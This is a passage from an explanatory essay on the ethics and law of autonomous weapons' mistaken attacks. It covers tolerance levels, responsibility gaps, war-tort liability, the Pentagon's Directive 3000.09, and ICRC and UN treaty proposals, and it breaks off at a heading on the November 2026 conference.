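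Piloted drones don't provide a reliable comparison either, because their pilots attacked many civilians deliberately. Human Rights Watch found that Russian forces increasingly used small piloted quadcopters to attack civilians in the city of Kherson from June 2024. Drone attacks there killed at least 30 civilians and injured 483 between May and mid-December of that year. Those deaths belong in any account of what human control can permit, but they don't show how often a pilot who is trying to spare civilians hits one by mistake. To compare pilots with autonomous drones on such mistakes, investigators would have to count how often each came across civilians and left them alone, and neither army has published such a count.

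## Can it be right to use a weapon that will sometimes kill the wrong people?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armies may use autonomous weapons if a proper count shows that the weapons make fewer mistakes than people, because fewer people would die. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, cite Arkin's work as an example of judging these weapons by their results. On this view, a ministry may tolerate accidents it knows will happen, much as it tolerates soldiers' mistakes, so long as fewer people die overall.

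The argument combines a factual claim, that the machines will err less, with a moral one, that a lower death toll is enough to justify using them. The factual claim still lacks evidence. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls the promised reduction in risk to civilians contentious for that reason. It also notes that a weapon's precision depends on how people use it as well as on its design.

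### Soldiers as they are

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, thinks autonomous weapons will do better than human soldiers because people are so bad at the task. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argued that critics compare the machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and always acts as intended.

Human Rights Watch has imagined a soldier who comes across a frightened mother and her children playing with toy guns. The organisation thinks a person would recognise the game and a machine might not. In Heller's version, the soldier has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die, there is fighting all around, and the boys are 15. To hold his fire, he must read the mother's look as fear rather than anger, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not fighters, and lower his weapon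 before he shoots by reflex.

Experiments support some of this. American military cadets who had just seen a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun. In another study, trained naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They gave too little weight to how reliable their sources were, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. The experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees.

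This is good evidence against assuming that human decisions are safe, and what the crew of the *Vincennes* did is consistent with it. But it doesn't show that a machine would do better, and Heller's evidence for that is much weaker. To show that programs can recognise uniforms, he cites one that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with 94.78 per cent accuracy. It made about one mistake in 19, on objects that nobody was trying to disguise. Programs have improved since, but Heller's claim that machines will comply with the law of war better than soldiers is still a prediction.

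Heller would replace human control during an attack with human certification before it. People would choose the kind of target and confirm that the weapon could do the job at least as well as soldiers. They could think slowly and consult others, and they would be less tired and frightened than a soldier under fire. This would help them avoid rash judgments, but it wouldn't help much with conditions that never occur to them. The engineers who left a growing error in the Patriot's clock also had plenty of time, as did those who forgot about the date line.

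### Tolerance levels for bridges, drugs and weapons

Simpson and Müller also defend the use of some autonomous weapons, but they deny that the lowest death toll settles whether using a weapon is right. They work within just war theory, in which each person has rights that a lower death toll cannot simply override. Their argument has five steps.

1. Anything that engineers build has a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that it ought to have. A bridge might have to last 100 years, withstand a moderate earthquake and carry vehicles of up to five tons. Whoever sets the level has to weigh the cost of building against the value of the bridge, the harm if it fails, and who would suffer that harm.
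2. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, then the builder, the inspector or a user is responsible. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years brings it down, and building for such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere, the deaths are nobody's fault.
3. For some products, a single failure proves nothing. Suppose regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug meets that standard, because that depends on how many others had them. The company may owe the patient compensation even if it did nothing blameworthy.
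4. A weapon's tolerance level has to cover how reliably it spares people who are not legitimate targets. It could in principle be permissible to use a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. The attack would still infringe the civilian's right not to be attacked. But overriding a right is not always unjust, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one.
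5. Everything then depends on whether morality requires a *strict* level, which permits no failures at all. Simpson and Müller say it doesn't, provided that the weapon distributes risk fairly.

The case for a strict level is that civilians never agreed to the risk and seem to gain nothing from it, while the attacker's own soldiers escape danger. Simpson and Müller compare this to a world where only the rich toads of *The Wind in the Willows* drive and everyone else has to walk. The first people to face cars on the road gained nothing from them, so a driver who ran someone over would always be to blame.

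They answer that civilians do gain if the weapon endangers them less than soldiers would have. To test whether this gain is fair, they take an example from the philosopher James Lenman and add two policies, G and H. In the example, everyone in a population of 20 million starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all | 40 |
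| E | 1 in 1 million for all | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. Lenman objects that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected, and that nobody could justify F to that million. Policy G also spreads risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. H would be fairer than G if it were available. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons resemble G because the attacker's soldiers face no risk, the other country's civilians face less than before, and no version of the technology could spread the remaining risk equally.

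They conclude that the weapon must pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. A weapon that meets both conditions might still be wrong to use for other reasons.

To explain why civilians should welcome a smaller risk, Simpson and Müller describe villagers whose valley often floods. A dam could burst and drown them, but they are better off with it if it prevents more drownings than it causes. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nature causes the floods, whereas the army that offers the safer weapon also creates the danger that the weapon reduces. Even if soldiers would kill more civilians, the weapon benefits civilians only if the army would otherwise have sent soldiers, and would have been right to.

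That may often be untrue. Simpson and Müller concede that such weapons could make war too easy to start, and Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to them, though he thinks it applies to most modern weapons. If a weapon halves the risk to civilians in each operation but the government launches three times as many operations, the total risk to civilians rises by half.

### Fewer deaths, but more of them civilian

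The following figures are invented. An army spends a year fighting in a district with 100,000 civilians, and the table counts only deaths that nobody intended.

| | Own soldiers killed by mistake | Civilians killed by mistake | Total | Risk to each civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| With weapon A | 0 | 50 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| With weapon B | 70 | 15 | 85 | About 1 in 6,700 |

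Weapon A halves the number of wrongful deaths, but all the remaining victims are civilians. Someone who counts only lives would choose it. Simpson and Müller's first condition rules it out, because civilians become two and a half times as likely to die so that soldiers can be safe. The same condition allows weapon B, even though 35 more people die than with A.

The fairness test forbids making civilians less safe than they were in order to protect the army, but it does not require soldiers and civilians to share the risk equally. A third weapon that killed no soldiers and 15 civilians would pass the first condition, although civilians would bear all the remaining risk. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that some writers would instead let soldiers reduce their own risk at the expense of civilians on the other side.

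Most people would probably agree that weapon A is unfair, since soldiers have training and protection, and many of them volunteered. But the rule seems harsh if a weapon would save all 80 soldiers and kill 21 civilians instead of 20. That weapon would still fail, even though 79 more people would die without it. An army could often avoid this dilemma by giving up a little of the safety it had gained. For instance, it could keep a few soldiers close enough to check targets, at some risk to them, to bring civilian deaths back below 20.

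### Reliable for whom, and where?

Both ways of judging the weapon assume that it has an error rate to compare with the soldiers' rate. Wood argues in *Ethics and Armed Forces* (2024) that no weapon has a single error rate. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. He would ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user.

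This matters for the moral argument because an error rate that is low on average can still be high locally. In another invented case, soldiers and a weapon each encounter 10,000 things they should not attack.

| | Encounters | Soldiers' wrong attacks | The weapon's wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Town | 1,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 10,000 | 12 | 7 |

The weapon makes fewer wrong attacks overall, but it doubles the risk to people in the town. This is the same trade-off as in Lenman's policy F, here within the civilian population. Simpson and Müller compare the risks to a country's civilians as a group, but the principle they take from Lenman protects each person, so an army would have to apply their test separately in each place. If the army used the weapon in the desert and soldiers in the town, it could expect four wrong attacks, fewer than if it used only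 the weapon or only soldiers.

Simpson and Müller thought the conditions would be easiest to meet in air combat, under water, in space and on nearly empty land. They also suggested that, within about a decade, weapons might patrol Ukraine's eastern border for Russian armour or hunt the pickup trucks on which the Islamic State group mounted heavy guns. Armoured vehicles have a distinctive shape and heat signature, but a pickup carrying a gun can look much like one carrying a water pump. The Lancet drone that lost its armoured target in 2024 suggests that even armour could be hard to follow, though it is only one case.

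Wood gives another example, a missile like the HARM, which generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, Wood blames the user's negligence, because anyone who knew the missile would have predicted the result. This is a useful correction for simple weapons, whose behaviour a competent user can predict. It helps less with system accidents, which surprise even competent people. It could also give a manufacturer or ministry an excuse, since almost any wrong target can look like bad use afterwards. They would have a better case for blaming the user if they had stated beforehand where the weapon is reliable and what training its users need, as a drug's label does. If another country buys the weapon and gives its crews half the training, the original error rate no longer applies.

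### Who answers for the dead?

Simpson and Müller's scheme leaves some deaths for which nobody is to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that this is a reason not to use such weapons, because somebody must be able to take responsibility for each death in a just war. Otherwise, he says, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives have nobody to tell them why the person died.

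He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and he considers three candidates for responsibility.

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also could not predict or control what it would do.
- **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will go astray and is responsible when they do. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices.
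- **The machine.** Responsibility makes sense only for something that people could punish or reward, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be fully responsible for their actions.

Simpson and Müller use the comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are undoubtedly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. People who entrust a lethal task to someone unfit for it are negligent, like people who let a learner driver take a car out alone.

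An army that deploys a weapon before it is ready can be blamed for the deaths that result, just as someone who lends a car to an unqualified driver can be blamed for a crash. It is harder to blame the army when the weapon has passed every reasonable test, because lending a car to a qualified driver isn't negligent. For those cases, Simpson and Müller have to rely on a different comparison, with a drug company that is responsible for the harm its product causes and may owe compensation but is not to blame. A state could take responsibility in the same way by investigating each death, explaining it to the family and compensating them. This would satisfy much of Sparrow's demand that someone be held responsible, although the family would still have no one to blame.

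Sparrow's argument hardly concerns accidents, which also helps their case. He specifies that the bombing of the surrendering soldiers was not a mistake. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for them, but he condemns weapons for which this lack of responsibility is typical. He also thought the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 were similar to long-range artillery, so he would presumably hold the commander who launched a Harpy responsible if it hit the wrong radar.

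So the answer to Sparrow mostly succeeds for accidents involving weapons that cannot revise their own goals. Its weak point is the regulator. A bridge inspector usually works for the public that will cross the bridge, but the official who sets a weapon's tolerance level works for the government that wants to use it. The people who would die if the level were too lax are mostly foreigners with no say in setting it. Simpson and Müller say that international organisations should hold badly run states to account, but they do not explain how.

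### Volunteering for the blame

In 2022, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard suggested another way to fill the gap. They said people should design, build or deploy an autonomous weapon only if they willingly accept responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including things nobody could have predicted. They call this a "moral gambit" because the people who accept responsibility are hoping that nothing terrible will happen. They also want militaries to choose software that people can understand, audit its use, and make amends for mistakes.

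Taddeo and Blanchard restrict the gambit to weapons that are not meant to kill. A volunteer may stake their own reputation, but with a lethal weapon they would be gambling with other people's lives. This seems right, because a commander's willingness to take the blame does not make the people below the drone safer. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, since a weapon meant only to destroy a radar may kill the crew inside it.

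In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) doubts that the gambit would work even within this limit. His first objection is that armed forces rarely hold their own people to account. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. Volunteers who expect the same treatment risk little by accepting responsibility, so they may use the weapons too freely.

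His second objection is that real accountability could make people too cautious. Officials are more likely to get in trouble for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. Chomanski cites an American drug regulator whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The regulator's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. A commander might similarly avoid using a weapon that would save lives.

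The second objection depends on the commander knowing that the weapon would save lives. The regulator had trial data that convinced even the reluctant supervisor, but an army with a new autonomous weapon will seldom have data that good. Until it does, some of the caution that Chomanski fears is sensible. He doesn't think his objections justify abandoning the gambit, and he would like more research on which kind of mistake matters more.

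### The view that no error rate is low enough

Other critics would oppose delegating killing even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The ICRC describes two main reasons. One is that people should keep a direct link between their intentions and each use of force. The other is dignity, the idea that how people die matters as well as whether they do. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, argued that a machine without morality or mortality cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person.

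People who hold this view would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons had a perfect safety record. They must also accept the consequences of that rejection if the machines turn out to be better than humans. Heller quotes the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons but think a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh that objection.

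Heller's main reply is that if it is wrong to kill someone whom no person has individually chosen, then older weapons and tactics are wrong too, yet few people have objected to them on that ground. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, goes after any submarine it finds within range. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular. He adds that the machine decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it.

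The first reply works against anyone who would ban every autonomous weapon but keep artillery. It works less well against the ICRC, which considers the problem most acute when weapons target people directly and sees a landmine as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill. The second reply overlooks that although people write the rules, nobody applies judgment to the particular case. The ICRC notes that a human who sees a lawful target can still decide not to attack. A soldier might spare an enemy who is bathing or carrying a wounded friend, a difference that would not appear in accident statistics.

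Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who simply ranks dignity above the risk of a mistaken death. That disagreement is about values, so better data will not settle it. But the dignity argument is much weaker for a ship's defences against incoming missiles than for a drone that targets people on foot, so it doesn't support the same answer for every weapon.

### Deaths that money or time could prevent

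Even if an army may tolerate some risk as worth taking, it still has a duty to reduce that risk. Simpson and Müller's second condition includes this duty by requiring the risk to be as low as is feasible, so an army's permission to use a weapon should lapse once a safer version becomes feasible. The condition also rules out full autonomy wherever having a human approve each attack would reduce civilian deaths. Heller would reply that human approval often makes things worse, a claim that armies could test.

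It is less clear how much an army must spend. In the bridge example, Simpson and Müller let cost limit the duty, because the money for a stronger bridge might do more good elsewhere. For weapons, they ask for whatever is technologically feasible. Taken literally, that would stop an army from ever using a weapon, since another year of tests might always reveal another fault. But if cost does count, the state could have paid to prevent some of the remaining deaths. Those deaths may still be defensible, but it would be more accurate to call them too expensive to prevent than unavoidable, and people could then debate how much the state should spend.

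Suppose a better sensor costs $20 million for the whole fleet and would prevent ten wrongful deaths, or $2 million per life. If the same government routinely spends $5 million to save one of its own soldiers, it will struggle to explain to the people the weapon flies over why it won't buy the sensor. The US Navy did pay to correct faults in Aegis after the *Gettysburg* shootdown.

Delay is harder to judge, because waiting can also lead to deaths. Suppose that soldiers would kill 20 civilians a year by mistake, a new weapon would kill 15, and six more months of work would reduce the 15 to 12. Waiting would lead to two or three extra deaths during those six months and then prevent three a year, so it would take about ten months of service for the improved weapon to make up for the delay. If the army could use the weapon now and add the improvement later, it would have no reason to wait.

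That conclusion depends on the army actually fitting the improvement, and American forces went into Iraq in 2003 with a known weakness in their IFF. It also depends on the army knowing that the figure is 15. If the true number could be several times higher, as it was for some early rockets, waiting to find out may be the safer choice.

Learning from one accidental death can also make later ones avoidable. The first time a rare combination of faults makes a weapon kill the wrong person, its makers may truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen it. But if the army understands what happened and keeps using the weapon in the same way, it has chosen to risk another such death.

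## What do law and military rules require when failures are foreseeable?

Under the law of war, an honest mistake that kills civilians is usually not a crime, even if better procedures would have prevented it. The law places more requirements on the choices people make beforehand, such as which weapon to use and where. Military rules also focus on those earlier choices, but neither the American nor the British rules on autonomous weapons set a limit on how often a weapon may fail.

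### How the law treats a mistake

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though the United States accepts many of its rules as custom that binds every state. Four of its requirements bear on accidents:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. They may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the treaty requires.
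- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the harm that attackers expect it to cause civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians low, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong.
- **Weapons review.** A state that develops or buys a new weapon must work out whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon's normal, expected use, so the state doesn't have to foresee every possible breakdown.

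These rules judge attackers by what they knew or should have found out at the time. They also protect civilians far more than the attacker's own side. The deaths of the three airmen whom Patriot missiles shot down in 2003 were mainly a matter for military discipline.

A mistaken strike can break the law of war without being a war crime. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a different building. The aircraft had moved off its usual course to avoid a suspected missile, and the coordinates then directed its sensors to an empty field. The crew therefore chose a large building nearby that matched the description. Some of the aircraft's communications had also failed. US Central Command's inquiry found that several people had broken the rules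 of engagement and the law of war, but that this was not a war crime because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. The charity objected that the military had investigated itself and asked for an independent inquiry.

This was close to a system accident, and people made every decision in it. The legal result would probably be similar if software had picked the building, because the most serious crimes under the protocol require someone to act "wilfully". Judges have disagreed about what that word covers. In the *Galić* case (2003), about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough but negligence is not. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read its own statute as requiring more than recklessness.

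Recklessness can also be hard to judge. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reviewed the 1999 F-15E attack that hit a passenger train at Grdelica. The crew fired a second weapon at the bridge after the first one struck the train. The committee recommended against a criminal investigation, but its members could not agree on whether the second shot was reckless.

### Does a failure still count as a mistake if someone forecast it?

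Suppose an army knows that its weapon wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 of the things it should spare, and that such an attack kills four civilians on average. If the weapon hits a bus, the army expected mistakes of this kind, even though it didn't know that this particular bus would be hit.

The proportionality rule does little to restrict these failures, because lawyers normally apply it to one attack at a time. In one encounter, the expected loss from a wrong attack is 0.0004 lives, which will hardly ever be excessive. But if a commander launches 1,000 drones and each encounters ten civilian objects, the expected loss across those 10,000 encounters is four lives. If the whole launch counts as one attack, the commander must weigh those four lives against the military advantage expected from it. If each drone's choice of target counts as a separate attack, nobody has to weigh the combined loss.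 Lawyers also disagree about whether "expected" harm includes harm from malfunctions and mistaken identity, or only harm to people near a correctly chosen target.

The crime is directing an attack at civilians, and the ministry has directed the weapon at enemy forces. Someone might still argue that the ministry intends the wrong attacks, because with a million encounters the weapon would be practically certain to make one. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, people intend a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". But car makers also know that some of their cars will kill pedestrians, and nobody calls them murderers. The comparison would fail if the error rate were so high that launching the weapon amounted to firing blindly into a town.

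The duty to take precautions is more demanding. A forecast of accidents gives an army reason to ask what it could feasibly do to reduce them, such as shortening missions, keeping out of towns or adding an operator. An army that knows only the failure rate can use the weapon less, but may have no particular fault to repair. Continuing without a remedy is much harder to defend when the army knows the cause, as the US military knew about the poor performance of its identification friend or foe (IFF) systems before the invasion of Iraq.

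An army may predict how often a weapon will fail without knowing which attacks will go wrong. Such a failure can still be an honest mistake about the particular target, but the prediction makes the decision to use the weapon in that way much harder to excuse. Courts have little experience of judging that decision separately from the mistake, since prosecutors usually start from a single attack and armies seldom publish the error rates needed to do so.

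### What the American directive demands

The stated purpose of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The current version, from January 2023, kept most of the 2012 policy, added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to help officials with the reviews. In 2026 Tan was still defending the directive's definitions against calls for an overhaul.

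Its main requirements are these:

- **Testing.** Developers have to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After a change to the software, they have to test again to make sure that its critical safety features still work.
- **Limits.** The weapon has to finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
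- **Lost communications.** A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle may not choose new targets when the link fails. It can still attack those that an operator had already selected.
- **Senior review.** Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the planned tests will establish reliability to a standard that fits the possible consequences of a failure.
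- **Legal review.** Lawyers have to examine the weapon at both stages.

The rule on lost communications prevents a semi-autonomous drone from becoming fully autonomous when an enemy jams it. It doesn't prohibit weapons that search for targets without a communications link, because developers can submit them for approval as autonomous weapons.

The senior review also has exceptions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it, though not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks don't need it, and this probably covers much of what the Patriot and Aegis do. The best-documented fatal accidents with highly automated weapons therefore probably involve a type of weapon that the directive exempts from senior review. The exemption may be reasonable, since armed forces have used these defences for decades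 and have little time to react to a missile. But the review would be a chance to ask whether the army had dealt with the causes of earlier accidents.

The directive's wording implies that some failures will remain, since it calls for developers to minimise them and to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It doesn't give a number or specify who decides what is acceptable. In practice, the American officials who approve the weapon decide.

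The reviewers could set a figure for each autonomous weapon and each kind of place, since no single figure would suit them all. The Pentagon has set numerical limits for other dangers. Since 1968 its standard for nuclear warheads has limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. In 2008 it decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Industry struggled to meet that standard, and in 2017 the Pentagon dropped the deadline. A number doesn't bind a ministry that can change it, but outsiders could see that the Pentagon had dropped the deadline, whereas they wouldn't know if officials quietly loosened what they meant by "acceptable".

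### Britain's version

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, requires systems to work as expected "within acceptable performance parameters" and calls for regular review of those parameters as the systems learn or move to new settings. Like the American rules, it sets no figures. It goes further on human control than the American directive, because it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Pentagon's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Both phrases allow a human to set limits before launch and do nothing afterwards.

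Britain has a more developed way of deciding when a risk is low enough. Its general safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means spending money on safety until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Ministry of Defence applies the same standard to the risks its equipment poses to service personnel and the British public. The standard is stricter than weighing costs and benefits equally, and it gives engineers a test to meet. If it were applied to autonomous weapons, the ministry would have to justify each safety measure it left out. But British safety law was written to protect workers and the public at home, and a foreign civilian near a target can't rely on it.

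### Making states pay without proof of fault

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. No one would have committed a war crime, and the victims' families would be left with nothing. Sparrow saw a similar gap in responsibility as a reason not to use such weapons. Crootof thinks a successful ban is unlikely and wants the state to be liable for the harm instead.

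The idea of a war tort borrows from the tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. The 2016 article defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible. That would exclude some system accidents, since an army that took every feasible precaution may not have violated the law. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. Relatives would then need to show who caused the death, but not which line of code or officer was at fault.

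Under a 1972 treaty, international law already makes a state that launches an object into space liable for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had asked for. In war, payment usually depends on the attacker's goodwill. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, but only in a 1996 settlement, and without accepting legal liability.

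Liability without fault would also change the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a repair costs a ministry $400,000 for each death it prevents, and compensation is $1 million per death.

| Rule | Chance that the state has to pay | Expected cost per death | Cheaper for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives must prove fault | 5% | $50,000 | Pay |
| No proof of fault, half the deaths traced | 50% | $500,000 | Repair |
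| No proof of fault, a quarter traced | 25% | $250,000 | Pay |

The third row contains one of the main objections. A state that doesn't acknowledge an attack would also deny the claim, and somebody would need the power to overrule that state. Russia, for example, has not acknowledged the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

Critics can also object that compensation turns a wrongful death into a fee. A rich army might decide that paying is cheaper than testing, and the table shows that this could be true. Crootof would keep criminal law for people who act wilfully, so a state could not buy permission to target civilians. The objection is weaker than it sounds for accidents, because armies already make these decisions and usually pay much less. Raising the amount would help if it is too low to encourage repairs.

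A harder problem is that the rule could be unfair to defenders. A country that defends its cities with automatic weapons would owe money for every accident, even if it had used them as carefully as possible and the war was not its fault. The rule could exempt defenders or charge the aggressor, but states rarely agree on who the aggressor is. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably pay the most, so they have little reason to accept the rule.

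Under this approach, accidents are tolerable at a price. It sets no maximum accident rate, and it might make a government more comfortable with a weapon that shouldn't be used.

### The operator as crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the crumple zone at the front of a car protects the people inside during a crash.

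In two of her main examples, Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, public accounts stressed the errors of the people who had taken over from automatic equipment. In another, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

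Parts of the military record fit this pattern, such as the inquiry into the *Vincennes*, which overlooked the contractor, and the reprimand that an army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown. A supervised weapon could make the problem worse. A ministry that gives one person eight seconds to reject a target can later say that a human was in control, even if that person could have done little.

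But the military punished nobody for the Patriot shootdowns or the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. In those cases, a more accurate complaint is that nobody was held responsible. Elish's idea also doesn't tell an investigator when an operator was at fault, and an operator can share the blame with a designer without being a scapegoat. The Uber driver was supposed to be watching the road. The navy had good grounds for judging the decision to fire from the *Gettysburg* irresponsible, even though the ship's equipment was faulty.

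A useful test would be to ask what another competent person could have done with the same screen, training and time. If most people would have made the same mistake, punishing one person will do little to prevent the next mistake. The test also applies to a fully autonomous weapon, where the nearest human is the commander who launched it. Investigators would have to ask what the makers and testers had told the commander about how the weapon could fail.

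### What the Red Cross would forbid

The ICRC wants a new treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a weapon is "unpredictable" if its design or use prevents the operator from predicting the outcome of using force. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, similarly wants to ban systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

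A strict reading of this would prohibit any weapon complex enough to have a system accident, since nobody can predict such an accident in detail. The word "adequately" makes the ban less sweeping. Artillery crews can't predict where each shell will land either, but they know roughly how widely the shells will scatter. An autonomous weapon might be predictable in this statistical sense if its errors were rare and its surroundings simple. If its makers knew the average error rate but had no idea what sort of object it would attack by mistake, a commander could not plan around the danger in the same way. A treaty would need to define which kind of prediction counts, or each government could decide that its own weapons were predictable enough.

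States had already drafted some language on this. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, one provision prohibits use of a weapon "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The draft also asks states to:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
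- prevent the weapon from changing its mission significantly without a human, for instance by learning as it goes
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself
- review changes to the software that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets.

To reduce unintended engagements, the draft calls for clear displays, instructions and training. It also requires states to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law. A pure system accident may involve no violation, so it could go uninvestigated. Air-accident investigators look into crashes whether or not anybody broke a rule, and a similar duty would help armies learn more about how their weapons fail.

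The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the experts' later draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

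The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then hand back. The bus is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and a weapon that recognises buses can't detect when that use has ended. A tank, by contrast, remains a military object. This rule would have excluded the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target for an autonomous drone, even if the drone had flown perfectly.

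### States that prefer their own rules

Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules and say that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. Other states reply that this law places duties on people and governments, and that machines leave gaps in accountability. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC also warned that responsibility for errors would become harder to establish.

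In a paper of 4 November 2026, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology and tactics changed, and could apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news outlet that compared the conference papers, reports that the United States proposed five years of work on such a document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

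Flexibility would help with testing standards, which could soon be out of date. But a government under wartime pressure could use the same flexibility to loosen its limits, as the Pentagon did with cluster munitions in peacetime. The positions differ mainly over who decides which accidents are acceptable.

| Position | Accidents it would still allow |
|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Those within whatever counts as adequately predictable |
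| Ban weapons that target people | Mistaken attacks on objects, and the deaths of people in or near them |
| Allow only targets that are military by nature | Cases where the weapon takes something else for a military object |
| Voluntary national measures | Whatever each government finds acceptable |
| Existing law only | Honest mistakes after all feasible precautions |

### The November 2026 conference

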